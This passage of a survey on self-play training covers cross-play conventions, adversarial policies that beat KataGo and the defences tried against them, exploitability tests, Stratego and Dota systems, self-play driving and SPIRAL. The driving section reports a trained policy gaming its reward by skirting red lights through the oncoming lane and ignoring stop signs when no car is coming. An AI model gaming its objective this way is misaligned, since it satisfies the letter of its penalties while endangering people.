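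On the six kitchens of OvercookedV2, self-play agents scored averages of between 145 and 195 with their training partners, but between −81 and 40 with agents from other runs. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored averages of between 137 and 211 with programs from other runs. Background knowledge from the model's training may help separately written programs agree, much as common knowledge helps people. Memorised solutions probably don't explain these scores, because the model could not name any of the six kitchens, and its programs also worked well together in two new ones.

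Chirra and colleagues also told the models to maximise the self-play score instead. More capable models then scored higher in self-play, but the gap between self-play and cross-play widened. So optimising only for play with copies of oneself encourages private conventions even when the optimiser is not a reinforcement learner.

### When a new teammate makes no difference

Some independent learners work well with unfamiliar teammates. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (December 2025) studied teams of two drones that chase targets and two observers that help the drones see the targets from further away. IPPO agents averaged 125 with their usual teammates and 129 when a separately trained Q-learner replaced one member of the team in each episode. Agents trained with a rotating set of teammates averaged 175 in the same test, but the difference from IPPO was not statistically significant.

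The study attributes this result to IPPO's changing teammates, which might prevent an agent from relying on fixed habits. This explanation does not hold in general, because the learners in laser tag and Hanabi also had changing teammates and still formed conventions. The task may matter more. A drone benefits when an observer is near a target, whatever the observer's habits, so the agents may have little need for conventions. The standard deviations were also larger than the averages, so the study could have missed a sizeable drop.

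### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned by playing itself. It differs from the independent learners described so far because Go has no hidden information and KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move. But it has the same weakness, because it learned only from positions that its own style of play produces.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), an adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but could not see the network's parameters. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

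The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then forbade such passes and trained a second adversary, using less than 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation. The second adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for KataGo to play well above the best human level, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined 10 million.

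Both adversaries lose to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. Human experts can also learn the ring strategy and use it to beat KataGo consistently.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already started some of its training games from positions with dangerous rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, then a new adversary trained against KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly.

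The table shows how often new adversaries beat the defended programs. Two of the results come from the project's own summaries, *Beyond the Board* (2024) and *Iterated adversarial training*.

| KataGo version | New adversary | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
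| December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with more such training | ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |

The defences worked well against the attacks used in training. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat the earlier adversaries in almost every game when it searched enough. But a slightly different ring fooled it again, as did a new attack, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The transformer version reached professional strength and also lost to ring attacks, so the convolutional design was not the cause.

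Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and misjudgements as the agent never exploits those misjudgements. That explains why KataGo had the weakness, but not fully why the weakness survived the nine rounds, in which 18 per cent of the games were against an adversary. KataGo learned each variant of the ring without learning the general rule, which human amateurs pick up easily. Adding the missing situations to training therefore helps only as far as the network generalises from them.

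### What each test can show

| Test | What a bad result shows | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exact exploitability | how much a worst-case opponent would win | the policy is close to equilibrium |
| Trained best response | some opponent wins at least this much | this challenger found no large weakness |
| Cross-play between seeds | separate runs formed incompatible conventions | runs of this algorithm fit together |
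| Head-to-head ranking | the policy loses to these rivals | the policy beats these rivals |

Only computing a policy's exact exploitability can show that no opponent would beat it, but this requires going through the whole game, which is impossible for Go. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, instead use search and reinforcement learning to train a challenger against the frozen policy. In small games, the challenger's winnings approached the exact value. In large ones, it learned to exploit even an agent built with AlphaZero, the self-play method on which KataGo's training is based. According to Wang and colleagues, the challenger won 90 per cent of Go games when the AlphaZero agent did not search and 65 per cent when the agent examined 800 positions per move.

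A challenger's result gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better challenger might win more. If the challenger plays both sides equally often and scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a win rate of $w$ means that exploitability is at least $2w - 1$. The ring attack's 72 per cent win rate therefore gives a bound of 0.44. A win rate of 42 per cent gives −0.16, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative. That win rate still reveals a weakness in KataGo, because a challenger that loses to amateurs should not win any games against it. The 4 per cent result is not evidence of safety, because another adversary did far better against the same program with much more search. The estimate also depends on the challenger, so a rise during training may mean that the challenger improved, not that the policy got worse.

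Cross-play between seeds is easy to run, but it assumes that different seeds can stand in for different developers. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for Other-Play in Yokai. The study varied details that developers might choose differently, such as the learning rate schedule and the number of layers, and trained eight agents for each of 22 versions. In the 11 versions that learned to play well, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Seeds were therefore a good substitute here, but the study covers only one game and one method, and all the developers would still have to agree on the algorithm.

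A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores is meaningful only if the scores are also high, because agents that act at random have no gap. The number of pairings can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because each agent appears in many of them. Eight agents give 56 ordered pairings between different seeds, but one unusual agent affects 14 of them. Wolski and colleagues avoided this problem by using each agent in only one pairing when they estimated the uncertainty.

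Head-to-head rankings mislead when wins form a cycle. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the ranking depends on who takes part. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors tournament has two players who always throw rock, one who always throws paper, one who always throws scissors, and one who chooses at random. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Always-paper beats both rock players, loses to scissors and draws on average with the random player, so it finishes first with an expected total of 1. The random player ties with the rock players at 0, although it is the only player that no opponent can exploit.

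## Why have systems trained by self-play become strong without guarantees?

The convergence theorems cover almost none of the best-known systems trained by self-play. The programs that mastered Go, Dota 2, StarCraft II and Stratego used neural networks and encountered only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. All of these games except Go also have hidden information. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the programs' strength, and each fits some systems better than others.

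### Fully observed games

The cause of the cycling in matching pennies is absent when players take turns and see everything. In a position with one move left, the best move doesn't depend on how the position arose, so once a learner has found it, it stays the best move however earlier play changes. Positions one move earlier then have settled values too, and so on back to the start. In the small poker game, by contrast, the value of calling rose from −1 to 0.5 as the opponent bluffed more often.

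Backgammon fits this explanation, and its dice also help with exploration. TD-Gammon's network estimated how likely each side was to win from a given position. After each roll, the program tried every legal move, played the one with the best estimate, and adjusted its previous estimate towards the new one. The program never explored deliberately, but the dice kept leading it into new positions. After 1.5 million training games, one version lost to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

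Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair later tested how much of this success was due to the game itself. They made small random changes to a copy of a network, played the copy against the original, and moved the original towards the copy if the copy won enough games. This also produced a competent player, without any reinforcement learning.

The argument from settled values assumes that the learner keeps visiting every position, which is impossible in Go. KataGo lost to trained adversaries in positions that had rarely come up in its own games.

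### Search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing its newest network against itself. The network suggests moves and estimates the result. Before each move, a tree search follows the suggestions through hundreds of continuations and concentrates on those that turn out well. The program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. After the game, the network learns to predict the search's choices and the final result. Each update therefore trains the network to imitate a player stronger than itself, whereas PPO learns only from the results of the policy's own moves.

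According to *Learning to Play* (2026), tree search with random sampling greatly improved Go programs from 2006 onwards, but they could not beat world champions until AlphaGo combined it with deep reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. A 100-point lead in Elo means an expected score of 64 per cent, so at a gap of more than 2,000 points, the network alone would almost never beat the version with search.

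Search can also correct mistakes during play, but only if it examines the continuations that reveal them. The ring attack still beat KataGo in most games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

### Games that reward general skill

Dota 2 and StarCraft II have hidden information and simultaneous moves, so neither explanation applies to them. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the games people enjoy are "games of skill". In such games, strategies of middling strength form many cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The strongest strategies beat nearly everything below them and form few cycles among themselves. If height is skill and width is the number of cycles, the game has the shape of a spinning top.

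The middle can be very wide. Suppose each player can send $n$ bits through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Players could use those moves to announce which strategy they are following, then win or lose on purpose according to any table of which strategy beats which. Czarnecki and colleagues used this idea to prove that the game contains about $2^n$ strategies for any chosen pattern of wins among them, including a single long cycle. Noughts and crosses allows about 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

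A learner that is trying to win has little reason to enter such cycles, but it may still get stuck in smaller ones. Suppose a strategy consists of a skill level and a choice of rock, paper or scissors. The higher level always wins, and the usual rules decide games between strategies at the same level. A learner that only has to beat its newest copy can move from rock to paper to scissors and back without ever gaining a level. But if each update has a one in ten chance of finding a strategy at the next level, the learner rises one level every ten updates on average, so cycling slows its progress but doesn't stop it.

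Training against past opponents removes even this delay. If the learner must beat a stored set of opponents that includes all three signs at its level, it needs a higher-level strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues proved a general version of this for games whose strategies fall into strict layers, provided the stored set is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies.

The evidence that real games have this shape comes from nine games. Real games also don't have strict layers, since KataGo loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat. The hypothesis is also less helpful for games in which the best policy must be random. In rock-paper-scissors, the three signs beat one another in a circle however skilled the players are, even at equilibrium. For such games, the hypothesis can explain why self-play improves from a weak start, but not why it would get close to equilibrium.

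### Past opponents

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, used PPO to train one recurrent network that controlled all five heroes on a team. It played four fifths of its training games against its newest version and the rest against earlier versions, more often those that were still hard to beat. It also received hand-designed rewards for intermediate achievements. In April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, then won 99.4 per cent of about 7,000 games against the public. But Czarnecki and colleagues note that human players found exploits in it.

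AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, first imitated human games and then trained in a league with three kinds of agent. Main agents played one another and past versions of every agent in the league. Main exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters were trained to find strategies that beat the whole league. In 2019, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

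DeepMind also compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment, with one map and one of the three races. Against a fixed set of test agents, agents trained by plain self-play were almost as strong as those trained with an equal mix of self-play and past opponents. However, their lowest win rate against any earlier version of themselves was much worse, which shows that they had forgotten how to beat some of those versions. Training only against past versions prevented this but produced weaker agents. Adding the exploiters made the main agents stronger still.

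Straka and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn a large strategy game without training against past versions of itself. Their Generals.io agent trained only against its newest version, for seven days on four GPUs. It used no human games, and its only reward was for winning or losing. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings while it played on the public ladder, and it beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18.

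The agent also had help from its first training games, which placed the two bases only 2 to 6 steps apart because a random player on a full-size map almost never finds the enemy base. The averaged network may also provide some of the benefit of a pool of past opponents. From 4,000 updates onward, it was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the newest network, which gives it an expected score of 59 per cent against that network. The lead had fallen to 32 points by 39,000 updates. Straka and colleagues' result shows that an agent can reach top-level play without a pool, but a pool might still have helped, because they did not test the agent against its own earlier versions for forgetting.

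### Two Stratego systems

The effect of regularisation is easier to isolate in Stratego, because neither of the two best-known Stratego systems used human games or a league. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks, and the opponent learns a piece's rank only when it fights. The pieces can be arranged in more than $10^{33}$ ways, so tracking every possible hidden state, as strong poker programs do, is impractical.

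DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) used R-NaD without search. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which combines a pull towards randomness with limited steps, as magnetic mirror descent does. A revised version, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026, according to *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026).

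| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Pull on the policy | towards a reference that moves during training | towards random play, weakening during training |
| Search during play | none | 1,000 simulated continuations, 40 moves deep |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, plus 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | about 163 million |
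| Main test against people | 42 wins in 50 online games | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Pim Niemeijer |
| World championship visitors | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

The cost estimates come from Sokota and colleagues, who relied on a DeepNash author's memory of how long it was trained. They also argue that DeepNash's online opponents were far below the top level and did not know they were playing a program. Niemeijer, by contrast, has won four world championships and more Dutch titles than anyone else. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned $100 for each win. The two systems never played each other because DeepNash's code no longer works.

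Ataraxos's training starts with a strong pull and large updates, then reduces both together. The same balance stopped the spiral in matching pennies, where a weaker pull needed smaller steps. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the pull too fast brought quick gains, but the policy then became too predictable, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit. Weakening it too slowly left the policy underdeveloped.

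Ataraxos has to guess the opponent's hidden pieces in order to search, so a second network, trained on its self-play games, generates likely arrangements of them. For each candidate move, the program plays out continuations with its own network on both sides and averages the estimated results. It then makes one more magnetic mirror descent update, for the current decision only, and draws its move from the updated policy.

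Adding search raised the network's rating from 2,095 to 2,218, an expected score of about 67 per cent against the network alone. The search has to stay close to the network's policy because the simulated opponent is the network itself, and an unrestricted search learns to exploit quirks that real opponents don't share. Without the penalty for moving away from that policy, the rating fell to 1,733.

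Most of the strength probably comes from training rather than search. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the network alone beat the top-ranked player, again Niemeijer, by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it won a second series by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws. The network also beat the third- and fourth-ranked players without search. Versions of the same method set new records in Hanabi and Dou Dizhu, where the theory of two-player zero-sum games doesn't apply.

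Ataraxos also shows that scale can be a misleading explanation for strong play. It trained on about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash and, by its authors' estimate, cost about a five-hundredth as much. It still trained on more games than any person could play in a lifetime, but the number needed evidently depends a great deal on the method.

### Driving

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, published by Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues in 2025, describes a driving policy trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs many road users at once, and one policy controls them all. The policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

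Driving is not zero-sum, because everyone wants to avoid a crash. Cycles of counter-strategies are therefore less of a problem than private conventions. To prevent such conventions, Gigaflow varies the copies by giving each road user its own reward weights as an input, so one may put avoiding collisions above everything else while another mostly cares about progress. *SHRED* (2026) points out that cars, pedestrians and cyclists still share the same movement rules and ways of choosing goals. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that Gigaflow's maps are all synthetic.

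Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They trained two models, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. On three benchmarks in the CARLA driving simulator, each scored out of 100, Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92. The better of the new models scored 30, 27 and 23.

These models' failures reflect what was and wasn't penalised in training. One of the models, a transformer, collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. But in 62 per cent of the 117 stop sign violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed, it had no other vehicle to yield to. Training penalised collisions but not ignoring stop signs, so the policy learned to stop mainly when another car was coming. It also learned to avoid red lights by driving round them in the oncoming lane, because the penalty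 applied only to crossing a line in its own lane.

The new models differed from Gigaflow in their maps and training as well as their size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scale. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) varied only the number of maps for policies trained by plain self-play. Their score rose from 0.31 with 10 maps to 0.87 with 1,000 and 0.91 with 50,000, and their collision rate fell from 50 to 9 per cent. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data raised the score from 0.60 to 0.72.

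These are all tests in simulation. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that a policy trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people and fail to coordinate with them, as happened in Overcooked.

### Language models

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation game. The aim was to improve their reasoning on other tasks, not to produce strong players. One model plays both sides, and its prompt tells it which role it has. It writes out its reasoning, then its move. After the game, training makes every response by the winner more likely and every response by the loser less likely.

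The training needed a change to the advantage estimate. SPIRAL has no critic, and the roles in a game can be unequal. For each game $G$ and role $p$, the method therefore keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the result $R_p$ and subtracts it:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha) R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}.$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. Suppose the first player at noughts and crosses wins 60 per cent of games, draws 20 per cent and loses 20 per cent. Its average result is 0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. A win is then worth about 0.6 to the first player and 1.4 to the second, while a draw counts against the first player and in favour of the second. If both roles shared one average, it would be 0, so neither player would learn anything from a draw and the first player would get too much credit for its wins. These errors cancel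 over many games, but they add noise. Without separate averages, the models stopped reasoning after about 200 updates and left their reasoning sections empty.

The table shows average scores on eight tests, mainly of mathematics but also of science and general knowledge.

| Model and training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, before training | 34.0 |
| after imitating 25,000 expert games | 39.7 |
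| after self-play on the poker game alone | 43.4 |
| after self-play on all three games | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, before training | 39.5 |
| after self-play on all three games | 49.6 |

A third base model gained 8.0 points, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0. Some of the larger gains may therefore come from learning to give organised answers, which other training can also teach. Self-play beat imitation of expert play, so it added something beyond practice with games. Liu and colleagues also report that training against fixed opponents worked less well than self-play.

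Absolute Zero, another 2025 method, has one model invent programming tasks and solve them, and it checks the answers by running the code. It also uses a separate average for each combination of role and task type.

### What each system adds

Apart from AlphaStar, whose league trains several agents with separate networks, every system in the table shares parameters between players.

| System | Training opponents | Human data | Search during play | Other additions |
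|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | newest version | expert-designed inputs in later versions | short lookahead in later versions | none |
| AlphaZero | newest version | none | tree search, also in training | none |
| OpenAI Five | newest and past versions | none | none | hand-designed rewards |
| AlphaStar | league with exploiters | human games | none | critic that sees the opponent's observations |
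| DeepNash | newest version | none | none | pull towards a moving reference |
| Ataraxos | newest version | none | simulated continuations | weakening pull, network that guesses hidden pieces |
| Generals.io agent | newest version | none | none | entropy bonus, averaged parameters, easier early games |
| Gigaflow | newest version with varied rewards | none | none | randomised vehicles and traffic |
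| SPIRAL | newest version | text used to pretrain the model | none | separate averages for each role |

Most of these systems trained only against the newest version of themselves, and several used no search or human data, so none of these additions is necessary in every game. The table can't show how much each addition contributed, because the games and computing budgets also differ. Comparisons within one system, such as AlphaStar's test of opponents and Ataraxos's test of search, are better evidence.

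### Beating people and being hard to exploit

A policy can beat most people without being close to equilibrium. Similarly, always-paper finished first in the rock-paper-scissors tournament even though always-scissors beats it every time.

In Stratego, no one can compute exact exploitability, because the game has about $10^{535}$ possible states, according to Zhang and colleagues. Niemeijer's series against Ataraxos is stronger evidence than an ordinary ranking, since he could adapt and Ataraxos could not. But 20 games are not many in which to find a weakness, and the adversaries that beat KataGo found its weakness through automated training. Because the code is public and a training run costs under $8,000, other researchers could retrain Ataraxos and then train a challenger against it.
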